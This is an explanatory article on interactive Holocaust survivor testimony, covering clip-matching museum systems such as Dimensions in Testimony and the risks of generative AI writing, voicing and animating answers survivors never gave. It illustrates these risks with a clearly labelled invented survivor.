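# Generative AI and the Testimony of Atrocity Survivors and Victims

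## What is interactive testimony?

Interactive testimony presents an atrocity survivor's account so that visitors can ask questions and get replies. Testimony is a first-hand account by a person who lived through or witnessed the events. In the usual museum version, called recorded interactive testimony, a survivor gives a long filmed interview, and software answers each visitor's question by playing the clip that matches it best, without creating any new words. Generative AI makes a second kind possible, in which programs write, voice and animate answers that the survivor never gave.

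Most of this work concerns the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of six million European Jews, because its archives are the largest and its last witnesses are now dying. The same methods apply to other atrocities, and Holocaust archives have advised groups documenting the genocides in Armenia, Bosnia and Cambodia.

### From marginal source to central one

Jews began collecting evidence of the Holocaust while it was still happening, in secret archives such as Oyneg Shabes in the Warsaw ghetto. In 1946 the psychologist David Boder made wire recordings of more than a hundred interviews with survivors. Goda, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Jewish responses to the Holocaust, cites research showing that up to two thousand survivors in at least fourteen countries gathered documents and thousands of written testimonies just after the war. Testimony was plentiful, but it lacked standing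 with courts and historians.

The prosecutors at Nuremberg built their case mainly on German documents. The Yiddish poet Avrom Sutzkever, who had survived the Vilna ghetto, testified there for nearly forty minutes, but in Russian, because the court could not find a Yiddish translator. Most books about the trial leave him out. At the later American trial of officers of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing squads, no Jewish witness appeared. Historians were also wary of survivors' accounts, and Raul Hilberg, whose 1961 book was the first comprehensive study of how the Holocaust was carried out, considered them subjective, unlike official records. Goda notes that the German historian Martin Broszat was still arguing in 1987 that "memory" and "sorrow" clouded Jewish accounts.

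The trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS official who had organised the deportations, opened in Jerusalem in April 1961 and changed the public's view. The police investigators preferred documents, but the prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, insisted on living witnesses and called 110 of them, only nine of whom had met Eichmann. In Yad Vashem's *The Eichmann Trial*, a podcast from Israel's Holocaust memorial, the historian Hanna Yablonka says that survivors in the 1940s had said "we" and spoken for a whole town, while those who testified in Jerusalem said "I". She adds that the judges ignored the testimonies almost entirely in their verdict. The trial therefore strengthened testimony's place in public memory much more than its weight as legal proof.

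Historians were slower to accept testimony. Yehuda Bauer acknowledged in 2010 that memory is fickle and that witnesses absorb what they later read, but he argued that documents mislead too. One of his examples is the minutes of the Wannsee Conference, where officials discussed the "Final Solution". Eichmann wrote them under orders to reflect what his superior wanted on record, as his testimony in Jerusalem revealed. Many other events left no documents at all. Bauer's working rule was that one testimony is interesting, two that converge deserve consideration, and ten that converge are proof. The rule depends on the witnesses being separate people with separate memories, so a text that a computer composes from ten testimonies does not count as another testimony.

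Video testimony began in 1979, when the television journalist Laurel Vlock and the psychiatrist Dori Laub, himself a survivor, started filming survivors in New Haven, Connecticut. Their tapes went to Yale University in 1981 and became what is now the Fortunoff Video Archive. It holds more than 4,400 testimonies, some over forty hours long, according to *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies*, an entry in EHRI's European research portal. The archive's interviewers let the witness lead, and their questions are mostly about time and place. Walden and Marrison (2023) point out in *Recommendations for Digitally Recording, Recirculating, and Remixing Holocaust Testimony* that when a witness fell silent, viewers could now see the witness's body, emotion and direction of gaze, which a transcript loses.

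In 1994, after making *Schindler's List*, Steven Spielberg founded what is now the USC Shoah Foundation, at the University of Southern California. It has the world's largest video collection of Holocaust testimony. The foundation currently has 60,394 video testimonies from 69 countries, in 45 languages.

### The last witnesses

About 196,600 Jewish Holocaust survivors were alive in January 2026, down from roughly 220,000 a year earlier. Their median age was 87. The figure comes from the Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation from Germany, and was reported in Axios' *The world now has fewer than 200,000 Holocaust survivors* (2026). In April 2025, *70% of Holocaust survivors will pass away in the next 10 years* (Grieshaber, 2025) reported the organisation's projections that nearly half of the survivors then living would die within six years and 90% within fifteen.

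Some 97% of living survivors were born in 1928 or later, so they were seventeen at most when the war in Europe ended. Almost no one who went through the Holocaust as an adult, with children to protect or a community to lead, is still alive. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, the fullest discussion so far of generative AI in Holocaust testimony, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) observe that interactive projects are also skewed toward people who were young at the time, since only they lived long enough for high-quality filming. Older writers such as Primo Levi left rich texts but no such footage.

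Schools and museums have long treated meeting a survivor as a central part of Holocaust education, and a recording can replace only part of that meeting. Kitty Hart-Moxon, who was a teenager in Auschwitz-Birkenau, gave the Shoah Foundation a nine-hour interview in 1998 and died on 25 November 2026, shortly before her hundredth birthday. A class can still watch the interview, but pupils can no longer ask her about anything she left out. Interactive projects try to preserve this exchange of questions and answers. It is less certain that they can than their popularity suggests. Walden and Marrison remark that people have "somewhat taken for granted" that digital technology solves the problem of disappearing witnesses.

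Recorded systems can respond only when a suitable clip exists. Kozlovski and Makhortykh see the main attraction of generative AI as its ability to overcome this limit, which would let the conversation continue beyond what was recorded.

### What the generative programs do

Three kinds of program are involved, and a developer can use them separately or chain them together.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting likely continuations. During training, it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in billions of passages, and after each round the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. To make the model imitate one person, developers can train it further on her interviews (fine-tuning) or supply her transcript along with each question. Either way, the model produces a probable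 answer, which may well be close to what she said if her interviews cover the question. The model can still reply fluently to questions they don't cover, drawing on how people in similar texts tend to talk.

A voice-cloning program converts a recording of someone's speech into a numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent. It can then read any text aloud in that voice. The text may be a transcript, a translation or something a language model has just written, and a listener cannot tell which from the sound.

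Developers train a video generation model on a great deal of footage until it can produce new footage from a written description, a photograph or a clip. For a talking face, they usually supply a picture and a soundtrack, and the model generates lip, eye and head movements to match the speech. It predicts these expressions, much as a language model predicts words. This is especially awkward for testimony, because gestures and silences were a large part of what made video testimony valuable.

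### Five steps, by how much is new

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicates" for "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". Kozlovski and Makhortykh reserve the term for systems with generative AI and call systems that play recorded clips "digital copies". This distinction is useful but a little coarse, because generative systems can differ greatly from one another. A finer scale measures how much of what the visitor sees and hears is new.

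Rosa Lindner, a survivor invented for this example, was fifteen when she arrived at Auschwitz from Łódź in August 1944 with her seventeen-year-old brother, Emil. Guards sent them into different columns, and she never saw him again. She told her story on video in Polish in 1996 and died in 2019. A pupil wants to ask, "Did you have a chance to say goodbye?"

1. *An unedited recording.* The teacher plays the 1996 interview. The interviewer never asked about a goodbye. Two hours in, Rosa describes the platform: "They took him away. I had his cap in my hand." She says nothing for eleven seconds and then goes on to the barracks. The pupil has to work out an answer from that, or accept that there isn't one.

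2. *Recorded clips selected by software.* Suppose Rosa also spent several days in 2014 answering a long list of questions on camera, much as survivors did for Dimensions in Testimony, the Shoah Foundation's interactive project. The software compares the pupil's question with that material and plays her reply to "When did you last see your brother?" Her words, voice and face are all real. Only the pairing is new, and a pairing can go wrong. If the software plays her account of parting from a school friend in Łódź, the pupil hears a true statement as the answer to a question Rosa was not answering.

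3. *Real words in a changed form.* The pupil speaks English, so one program translates the 1996 passage, a clone of Rosa's voice speaks it, and a video model reshapes her lips to fit. The memory is hers; the English sentences and their sound are not. Small choices count here. Rosa's Polish was "zabrali go", "they took him away". A program that renders this as "he was taken" has removed the people who did it. Giving a voice and a face to a written memoir, which Kozlovski and Makhortykh propose for authors like Levi, belongs on this step too.

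4. *New answers written by a model in the survivor's name.* Now a language model replies, in Rosa's cloned voice and with her generated face: "No. There was so much shouting. I called his name, but I don't think he heard me." It is believable, and other survivors may have described something similar. Rosa never said it. She may not have called out at all.

5. *Words for a victim who left no testimony.* The pupil puts the same question to Emil. The SS murdered him that autumn, and he left no letter or diary. A model composes his reply from the accounts of people who lived. Kozlovski and Makhortykh, who regard such duplicates as still speculative, warn of a "memory loop", in which survivors' existing testimonies largely determine what the dead appear to have said.

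The largest of these steps is from selecting or converting Rosa's words to writing new answers. A teacher with the original footage can check every selected or converted reply against it, but a pupil who hears a new answer leaves with a claim about August 1944 that does not come from a witness. Some uses are close to the boundary between the two. Kozlovski and Makhortykh mention programs that would tone down graphic detail for young children, and it is hard to say how many details a program can remove before the account stops being the survivor's own. The broader term generative extension covers any use of a generative model to produce words, voice or images of a survivor or victim that no one ever recorded. It includes both the cloned-voice translation and the invented replies.

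### Authenticity, consent and fidelity

Three tests, all older than the technology, apply to every system on this scale. Walden and Marrison list provenance, integrity, ownership and authenticity among the questions that testimony has always raised. A system can pass one test and fail another.

A record of testimony is authentic if it is what its presenter claims it is, a particular witness speaking on a particular occasion. Archives establish authenticity through provenance, the documented origin of a record and of every later change to it. The 1996 tape of Rosa is authentic testimony even if she misremembered something. The reply about calling Emil's name is not authentic testimony, however carefully a museum labels it, because Rosa was not its source.

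Consent means that the person agreed to this particular use with a fair understanding of what it involved. The usual evidence is a release, the agreement in which an interviewee says how an archive may use the interview. Emil did not agree to any use. Rosa could have signed a release in 1996 without any idea that a program might someday speak in her voice. If she had lived a few years longer, she might have approved a model that answers for her, which would settle the question of permission but would not make the model's answers true.

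Fidelity is how closely a system's output matches what the witness said, in content, wording and context. The clip about the school friend keeps Rosa's exact wording but fails on context. "He was taken" fails slightly on wording. The shouting and the unanswered call fail on content, since she described neither. Nobody can measure fidelity for Emil, because there are no words of his to compare.

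## How do recorded interactive testimonies answer questions?

Visitors to Holocaust museums tend to ask survivors the same questions, and recorded interactive testimony depends on this. If a survivor has already answered most of the likely questions on film, a program only needs to find the right clip. The Nixon presidential library had a simple version in the early 1990s. Visitors picked one of more than 280 set questions from a computer screen and watched Nixon answer it.

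In *Time-Offset Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor*, Artstein, Traum and colleagues (2014) proposed letting people ask a recorded survivor questions in their own words. Their demonstration had only 19 recorded statements, so it worked well only for someone who already knew what the survivor had said. The demonstration grew into Dimensions in Testimony, which their laboratory at the University of Southern California (USC) built with the Shoah Foundation and the company Conscience Display.

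### Collecting questions and filming answers

Pinchas Gutter, a survivor from Łódź, was the first person to record a full interactive testimony. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes how his interview questions were prepared. Heather Maio of Conscience Display drew on twenty years of museum work to make a first list. Historians, trauma specialists and museum educators suggested additions, and she consolidated the questions into a "Top 99". The team took another 746 questions from note cards that students filled in at a commemoration event in New Jersey. They also wrote questions to prompt particular stories they knew Gutter could tell.

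Filming took five days in March 2014. Stephen Smith, then the Shoah Foundation's director, asked most of the questions. He and Gutter knew each other well, which helped but also meant Gutter might leave out things Smith already knew. So the team also had strangers, teenagers and some children as young as eight ask questions. The team cut the footage into 1,420 clips, from a one-word "yes" to stories several minutes long.

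Before automating the replies, the researchers tested the clips by having about 120 people talk to Gutter's image on a screen while hidden staff listened and pressed buttons to play suitable replies. The clips directly answered at least 58% of what people said. In a sample of these conversations, the experts' Top 99 accounted for only 29% of the visitors' remarks. People wanted to know about Gutter's family and his present life, and four of them asked in the same words where he lived now, which no clip directly answered.

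The team filmed for two more days in August and added 597 clips. People then checked visitors' remarks from three later days of testing against the whole collection and found a direct answer for at least 95% of them. Most of the rest will never have one. In an earlier draft of the paper, Artstein and colleagues describe a visitor who heard Gutter talk about carrying heavy stones in a labour camp and asked what the purpose was. A survivor in the room could have told him, but nobody can film a reply to every follow-up question a story might prompt.

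Later interviews also covered about a thousand questions over a week. Sam Harris, who survived as a child hidden in a camp near Dęblin, answered for five or six hours a day and kept changing his T-shirt because it was soaked with sweat. He said that to answer a question about a hanging, he had to put himself back in front of it. USC Dornsife's *Scholars Consider Ethics, Possibilities, and Critiques of New Dimensions in Testimony* (2017) describes a conference panel where Smith read out questions the team had asked itself, including whether it was right to ask elderly people "hundreds of disconnected questions" about the worst moment of their lives.

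### The camera rig and the "hologram"

Any clip may have to follow any other, so the footage has to look like one continuous sitting. Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) report in *New Dimensions in Testimony* that Gutter wore identical clothes every day and that the crew laid old footage over the live picture to match his posture. The team still noticed differences in how his clothes folded and in his mood.

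Gutter sat under a dome of LED lights, facing two cinema cameras that stood about as far apart as a pair of eyes. Cheaper cameras in an arc around him, one every six degrees, filmed him from other angles. The interviewer sat off to one side behind a curtain, and Gutter saw the interviewer's face only in a mirror lined up with the main cameras. When he looked the interviewer in the eye, he was looking into the lens, which is why he seems to look at the visitor.

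Eva Schloss, another survivor whom the foundation filmed this way, called the set-up "the cage". *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) reports that the first installation in Los Angeles cost $2.5 million. Crews later used a smaller rig to film survivors near their homes.

Museum visitors see flat video, usually on a tall television that shows the survivor at about life size, or on a translucent screen. Newspapers and some scholars have called this a hologram, and the Illinois Holocaust Museum shows it in a "holographic theater". True holograms record the light coming from an object so that viewers can see it in depth, and from different sides, without special glasses. The extra camera angles are for displays that may exist one day, since software can blend neighbouring views to show Gutter from anywhere in front of him.

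The word "hologram" also wrongly suggests a computer-generated figure, since everything on the screen is film of a real person. Papier (2023), in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor's Hologram?*, rejects the word for the present systems. She also doubts the foundation's preferred term, "interactive biography", because the survivors tell their own stories without a biographer. She suggests "interactive testimony" instead.

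### How the program picks a clip

When a visitor speaks, one program turns the speech into text and a second, NPCEditor, scores the clips against that text. People first have to show NPCEditor which clips answer which questions. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015) describe 6,947 questions from the filming, the hidden-operator sessions and early tests. Staff linked these questions by hand to clips that answered them, making 9,425 links.

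From these pairs NPCEditor estimates which words tend to appear in the answers to questions containing certain other words. If a question contains "eat", for example, "soup" and "bread" become likely in the answer. For a new question, the program predicts the words of the answer and scores each clip by how closely its transcript fits the prediction. Let *s*(*q*, *c*) be the score of clip *c* for question *q*, let *b* be the clip with the highest score, and let *t* be a fixed threshold. The rule is:

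> Play *b* if *s*(*q*, *b*) ≥ *t*; otherwise play a fallback.

The software sets the threshold *t* using the training data, where it can count how often it plays an unsuitable clip and how often it holds back a suitable one. Raising the threshold makes it play fewer unsuitable clips but hold back more suitable ones. The designers would usually rather the survivor seem not to have understood than confidently answer the wrong question.

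When the system can't match a question to an answer, it plays a fallback, which is also a recording. After the first failure, Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question. After the second, he says he doesn't know, and after the third, that he can't answer. After the fourth, he suggests another topic, and after the fifth, he starts telling a story. Any successful match resets the count to zero.

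The interviewers had to ask survivors to say many of these lines. *Obsolescence, Forgotten* (Alexander, 2021) describes a scene from the documentary *116 Cameras* in which Schloss, then 88, tries to repeat "Maybe you should try to reboot". She says "rebook", and the interviewer gives up. When the film scholar Noah Shenker tried her recording at a New York museum in 2018, it did not answer his questions and then crashed.

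The program breaks this rule only to avoid repetition. If it has played the best clip within the last four turns and another clip also passes the threshold, it plays the other one.

Rosa Lindner, the invented survivor, can show how all this produces a wrong match. A pupil has just heard her mention her brother Emil and asks, "Did you have a chance to say goodbye?" The pupil means Emil, but the program scores only the sentence, and the sentence doesn't name him. Suppose that *t* is 0.45 and the scores are:

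| Clip | Score |
|---|---|
| Rosa parts from a school friend in Łódź | 0.58 |
| Rosa last sees Emil, on the platform | 0.49 |
| Food in the barracks | 0.06 |

The system plays the clip about the friend because Rosa says "goodbye" in it. She never uses that word about her brother Emil, since they never said goodbye. Unless the clip makes clear whom she is talking about, the pupil may believe that Rosa and Emil hugged when they parted.

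Raising *t* to 0.60 would block both the wrong clip and the right one, and Rosa would ask the pupil to repeat the question. The pupil would do better to ask again with the threshold unchanged. She would then hear about the platform, because the friend clip has just played and Emil's clip also passes the threshold. For a lasting fix, someone has to read the log, link this wording to the platform clip and retrain the program.

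### How often the match is right

Traum, Georgila and colleagues tested the Gutter prototype on 400 remarks from a day of trials in late 2014 and reported the results at two threshold settings. The lower error figure in each row comes from accurate transcripts and the higher one from automatic speech recognition.

| Remarks that got a fallback | Wrong clip | Suitable clip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14–16% | about 64–66% |
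| 30% | 10–11% | just under 60% |

Moving from the first setting to the second replaces one reply in ten with a fallback, and about half of the replaced replies were suitable. A stricter threshold is therefore an inefficient way to avoid errors. Training on all the linked questions, instead of only those from the filming, was more effective. It cut the error rate by about a third, and the improvement had not levelled off.

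The test was fairly lenient because all 400 remarks had a suitable answer among the 1,726 available clips, and the judges also accepted clips that answered indirectly or included irrelevant material. If 95% of visitors' questions have a recorded answer and the program finds it 64% of the time, visitors get a suitable clip for about 61% of questions. The overview by Traum and colleagues from the same year gives a slightly higher figure, "over 2/3rds of the time".

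The best speech recogniser got only 5% of words wrong, but many of its errors were in the names that matter most in a testimony. It turned "Where is Łódź" into "where is lunch", and Majdanek, the camp where the SS murdered Gutter's parents and twin sister, into "my dannic". A recogniser trained on the project's own material got the names right but misrecognised "restaurant". In an early museum session, a visitor asked whether Gutter had ever met Hitler. The recogniser produced "mermaid Hitler", and the system asked the visitor to repeat the question. On the second try it played the right clip, in which Gutter explains how unlikely it was that a little Jewish boy in Poland would have met Hitler.

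These measurements come from one survivor's 2015 prototype. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so current installations probably handle names better. Wrong matches still spoil the experience. *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses* (Kolb and Kranzlmüller, 2021), a study of a German 3D testimony, found that users' enjoyment correlated with how often the answers matched their questions.

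### What happens when people ask

Cayo Gamber of George Washington University studied the people asking the questions, using the recording of Renée Firestone at the Holocaust Museum in Los Angeles. Firestone was a fashion designer who had survived Auschwitz-Birkenau. For *AI Technology, Holocaust Survivors, and Human Interactions at Holocaust Museums* (2023), Gamber questioned the recording herself for more than fifteen hours, then watched fifteen other people question it one at a time, for thirty to ninety minutes each. Her 2025 paper reports on twenty people she observed.

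Visitors had to learn to ask single, self-contained questions. Double questions usually failed. When one visitor asked how Firestone felt when people asked about the Holocaust and how she responded to deniers, the only reply was "I still don't catch what you are asking me". Follow-up questions such as "What happened to you afterwards?" also failed, because the program could not connect "afterwards" to anything said earlier. Some visitors resorted to the museum's sheet of suggested questions. By 2023 the museum had removed the push-to-talk microphone, so if two visitors discussed how to phrase a question, the system treated their discussion as a question.

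Gamber's questions illustrate the system's limits. In one clip, Firestone remembers asking a prisoner functionary when she would see her parents again, and being told that she would join them when she too went up the chimney. In another, she calls the burning chimneys her most painful memory. Gamber wanted her to connect the chimneys with her mother, whom the SS had sent to the gas chamber, and asked about it directly. The system returned to the story about the prisoner functionary. No interviewer's question had led Firestone to make the connection aloud, so the recording did not contain it. Gamber found this frustrating, but she was also glad that Firestone's answers would remain her own.

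She also asked about sexual violence. "Were you ever violated in Auschwitz?" brought up an unrelated clip, probably because no interviewer had used the word "violated." After several rewordings, she asked whether men ever came into the women's side of the camp. Firestone then described a day when male prisoners came in, including her father, and she tried to hide because she was ashamed of her shaved head. Gamber treats this reply as a lucky mismatch, though it does answer the question as worded. It did not answer her original question, and a visitor could not tell from it whether Firestone had nothing to say about rape or had never been asked.

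People also asked the recording blunter questions than they would probably have asked the woman in person, such as how much she weighed at liberation. All fifteen people in the first study told Gamber that they found the encounter poignant, but this is weak evidence because Gamber was sitting with them, and she admits that her presence may have made them persist. She didn't count failed matches or compare the recording with an ordinary video. Her studies are most useful as a close description of misunderstandings between people and the software.

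In larger theatres a museum guide often repeats the audience's questions in a form the program can handle. This improves the matching, but the guide can change the question. In one session that Traum and colleagues transcribed, someone asked Gutter what he did "in the first years" after liberation, and the guide repeated the question with "immediately" instead. Gutter told a story about finding a wagon and two horses that morning and driving them to Theresienstadt, but said nothing about the years that followed.

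### Other survivors and other systems

According to Benjamin Lee, a computer scientist whose grandmother survived Auschwitz, Dimensions in Testimony was in a dozen institutions on three continents by September 2025. In Illinois, Lee (2025) sat down to question the life-size image of a survivor named Sam, but left before it had finished answering another family's first question. He had imagined his grandmother giving the same answer for the hundredth time, identical down to the pixel.

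One of the Illinois museum's survivors, Aaron Elster, hid with a Polish family as a child and died in 2018. Two years later, Lesley Stahl of the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed his recording. It answered her questions about his life with long stories. When she asked about the day's weather, it played a line he had filmed for questions the recording could not answer: "I'm actually a recording. I cannot answer that question."

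Britain's National Holocaust Centre and Museum worked with the same USC groups on its Forever Project. These systems also serve survivors who are still alive. Joan Salter, one of the project's survivors, told Papier that after thirty years of public speaking she found the travel tedious and had hoped to go on speaking "without having to give a live performance".

The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York offers *Survivor Stories*, which lets visitors ask questions of ten survivors shown on a life-size screen. An online version accepts typed or spoken questions and replies with video clips. According to Lee, museum officials worried that a visitor who watched only one camp prisoner's testimony might conclude that every survivor had spent the war in a camp. Including ten survivors reduces that risk, but each additional person requires another set of filmed answers.

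StoryFile, which Maio co-founded, makes interactive video interviews commercially, including one with the survivor Sonia Warshawski. The method can also work without film. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, built a chatbot that answers by retrieving sentences from the papers of Ray's father, Fred, whom Lee describes as a Holocaust survivor. Ray found the chatbot disappointing because so many of the papers were practical or cryptic. They were not written to answer questions, unlike the responses recorded in a week of filming.

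The foundation has used its method for another atrocity, the Nanjing Massacre. In December 2017 the Nanjing Massacre Memorial Hall unveiled a Mandarin interview with Madame Xia, who survived the Japanese army's killings in the city eighty years earlier. The interview is part of Dimensions in Testimony and works in the same way. Because the matching relies on words, the questions that staff have linked to clips in English are of little use for an interview in Mandarin.

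### An illusion of conversation?

Papier argues that what visitors experience as a conversation is "programmed or directed testimony". The survivor answered an interviewer's question years ago. Editors removed that question, and the visitor's question now takes its place. She cites other researchers who say the interface keeps visitors from realising that they are searching an archive. The publisher's summary of Presner's *Ethics of the Algorithm*, a 2024 book on computing and Holocaust testimony, similarly refers to an experience that "seems to replicate an actual conversation".

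The makers acknowledge that software chooses the answers. In a 2016 *Guardian* article, republished by March of the Living as *The virtual Holocaust survivor*, Traum was asked whether the responses were Gutter's or an AI's. "In a way it's both," he said, since Gutter spoke every word and the technology decided which recording to play. Smith preferred to call the system a voice-activated search engine.

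Traum, Jones and colleagues also made some choices that weaken the illusion of a live conversation. They kept answers whole, including long pauses. They could have used animation to smooth Gutter's movements between clips, but chose a visible half-second dissolve so that people could see where each answer ended. But they also took great care over eye contact, matching clothes and a looped film of Gutter listening, all of which make it easy to forget that he isn't actually listening to the person asking.

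On the 2017 panel, Shenker objected to the control that interactive testimony gives visitors. Gutter told his 1995 testimony to the foundation from start to finish, but in the interactive version visitors set the order. Shenker thought their questions leaned towards trauma and emotion and away from historical knowledge. He also thought that listening suffered. *The Ethics of the Algorithm* (Presner, 2014) describes the usual ethics of video testimony as a duty to listen, understand what the survivor has shared and carry it forward. A visitor who is thinking of the next question may do less of this.

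Smith replied that survivors had long faced random questions in classrooms. After a 45-minute talk, pupils ask why it happened and what it means for them, and rarely whether a deportation fell on the seventh or the eighth of May. Smith said these questions were why survivors went to schools. This answers the complaint about order well, especially as many sessions begin with a short version of the survivor's life story, but it is less convincing on control. A survivor in a classroom can correct a bad question, refuse it, or notice that a child is upset, while a recorded survivor can respond in these ways only if the crew happened to film a suitable line.

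Alexander worries that the system removes silence, hesitation and the small changes between one telling and the next, which often reveal trauma. She is only partly right about silence. The long pauses within Gutter's answers remain, but the recorded Gutter cannot respond to a question with silence, because the system plays a fallback response within seconds if no answer matches.

Her point about repeated tellings is harder to answer. Lee's grandmother gave the day and month of her birth with three possible years, and explained that she couldn't remember which was right. An interviewer who asked her could have filmed that explanation. But she left decades of statements, tapes and official forms, some with one year and some with another. A program matching questions to that archive would play or print whichever answer scored highest, and the visitor would learn of only one year.

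## What changes when a model writes the answers?

A language model could answer a question about the birth date of Lee's grandmother better than clip matching can. Given all her tapes, statements and forms, it could reply that they show different years and that she couldn't remember which was right. An interviewer wouldn't have needed to anticipate the question. But a program that can write new sentences in a survivor's name can also write ones that nothing on the tapes supports.

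### One question, four stages

The system Kozlovski and Makhortykh have in mind would rephrase a survivor's testimony, answer questions the survivor was never asked, and deliver the replies with a synthetic voice and a generated face. A common design has four stages: retrieval, drafting, voice and face. Rosa Lindner, the invented survivor, is again the example. A pupil asks her in English, "Did you have a chance to say goodbye?" Rosa's only words on tape about losing her brother Emil are "They took him away. I had his cap in my hand."

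The first step is retrieval. The developers have cut Rosa's transcript into passages of a few hundred words and run each through an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the pupil's question and picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. This can connect "goodbye" with "they took him away", although the two have no words in common. The passages from Rosa's transcript are in her own words, but the transcript leaves out her eleven seconds of silence, and a passage may start just after she has named the person she is talking about. Suppose the software returns two passages, one about the platform and one about parting from a school friend in Łódź. If the collection holds many survivors' interviews and the search isn't restricted to Rosa's, a third passage may describe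 another woman's goodbye.

The software then puts the passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer briefly as Rosa, in the first person. The language model writes:

> No, we never said goodbye. The guards pulled Emil away from me, and I was left holding his cap. I kept it for as long as I could.

| In the draft | On the tape |
|---|---|
| "we never said goodbye" | Nothing either way, though it is a fair guess |
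| "The guards pulled Emil away from me" | "They took him away"; she mentions no pulling |
| "I was left holding his cap" | "I had his cap in my hand" |
| "I kept it for as long as I could" | Nothing |

A teacher who quickly checked this draft against the transcript might well approve it. Its last sentence is what people often say about a keepsake. But at Auschwitz the SS took new prisoners' belongings soon after they arrived, so Rosa probably lost the cap within hours. The pupil will imagine something different from what probably happened.

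Two pupils who ask a model the same question may get different answers, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, a Nazi children's book of 1938, came out. The first session gave her the wrong author but also pointed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, which she confirmed. In a later session, the output stated that Goebbels had never mentioned it. A third session gave her a link to a "scholarly" resource that was in fact a neo-Nazi edition. She noticed these errors because she knew the material, and she concludes that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". Developers can make the software always choose the most probable word, which makes answers more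 repeatable but does not make them more accurate.

The voice program has to set how fast Rosa speaks, which words she stresses and how upset she sounds, none of which a text contains. On the tape she falls silent after mentioning the cap, while the clone goes straight on to the invented sentence. Her accent in English is also a guess, because she told the story in Polish. The video model then adds where she looks and perhaps a tear. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Our Memories of the Holocaust Risk Being Rewritten*, by a survivor's grandchild, describes the result as "a memory that appears more complete than the actual memory". The writer thinks people are tempted to do this because they want to come closer to the dead and repair what is broken, with no intention to deceive.

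If a museum wants to show a survivor as the girl on the platform instead of as a woman in her sixties, the video model has even less source material. In the essay collection *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Jana Keck of the German Historical Institute Washington reports that some projects have used photographs of adult survivors to generate images or videos of them as children or teenagers, and that exhibitions seldom label these clearly. Image models also tend to turn women into implausibly young girls who are white, slim, conventionally pretty and often subtly sexualised. Keck objects to correcting the faces by asking the model to make them look "more Jewish", because that requires a fixed idea of what Jews look like.

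### Three designs

How much of this reaches the pupil depends mainly on what the developers allow the language model to write.

In the strictest design, quoting only, the model may search the testimony and explain things in its own name, but every word it attributes to the survivor comes from a recording or a document. Zekher, an open-source chatbot, works this way. It answers factual questions from Yad Vashem's Holocaust Lexicon and then offers audio from David Boder's interviews with survivors. The developer instructs the model not to summarise testimony and to say when the Lexicon lacks the information. An earlier version took its answers from the testimonies, and the developer changed this partly to avoid misrepresenting survivors. A quoting system can still pick the wrong passage. It can also mislead through the way it introduces a quotation. If the model announces "Rosa explains why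 she couldn't say goodbye" and then plays the platform clip, the pupil will take it as an explanation that Rosa never gave.

A second design lets the model paraphrase the passages it retrieves. This makes a long interview usable in a short conversation, but the model can omit or add things. The Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarize five testimonies recorded in 1995. One came from Luisa D., who was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. According to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories*, Luisa was desperate with thirst, so her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips. ChatGPT left this out. The incident takes up only a sentence or two of a long interview, and to keep it, a program has to rank those sentences above the dates and place names around them. Five testimonies are a very small sample, however,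 every summary omits most of its source, and a better model or prompt might have kept the incident.

In the third design, developers fine-tune a model on the testimony and let it answer freely. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to use Rosa's vocabulary and the facts of her life, but its answers don't cite passages from her testimony. A four-hour interview runs to about 30,000 words, a tiny amount compared with the text the model was already trained on, so on any subject Rosa didn't cover, other people's words largely determine the reply. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think such a system could come closer than any earlier one to the experience of meeting a survivor. They also want it to say "I" when it quotes and to add a disclaimer when it goes further, for instance by attributing an experience to someone else. Doing this reliably would also require retrieval, because a model that is only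 fine-tuned has no dependable record of which of its sentences are quotations.

| Design | Reply to the pupil | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting only | "They took him away. I had his cap in my hand." | Play the recording around the clip |
| Paraphrase | "The guards pulled Emil away from me, and I was left holding his cap." | Read the retrieved passages, if the system shows them |
| Free answering | "There was so much shouting. I called his name." | Search the whole interview for something that isn't there |

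### How small error rates add up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of a system's answers contain a detail the testimony doesn't support. Let *p* be that rate and *n* the number of questions a visitor asks. If each answer is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened in the others, the chance of hearing at least one unsupported detail is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of a model's answers contain something invented, the chance of getting at least one such answer in 20 questions is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. In a class of thirty where each pupil asks one question, the chance that somebody hears one is 45%.

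| Answers with an unsupported detail | Chance of at least one in 20 questions |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 88% |

The formula uses the same error rate for every question, but real errors probably cluster where the witness said little. If the testimony covers nine in ten of the questions people ask, and the error rate is 0.5% on those and 15.5% on the rest, the average is still 2%. A visitor who asks 20 questions that Rosa covered has a 10% chance of hearing at least one invented answer, while one who asks 20 that she didn't cover has a 97% chance. The second visitor is the reason a museum would want a generative system, because a clip player would have no recorded answers to her questions.

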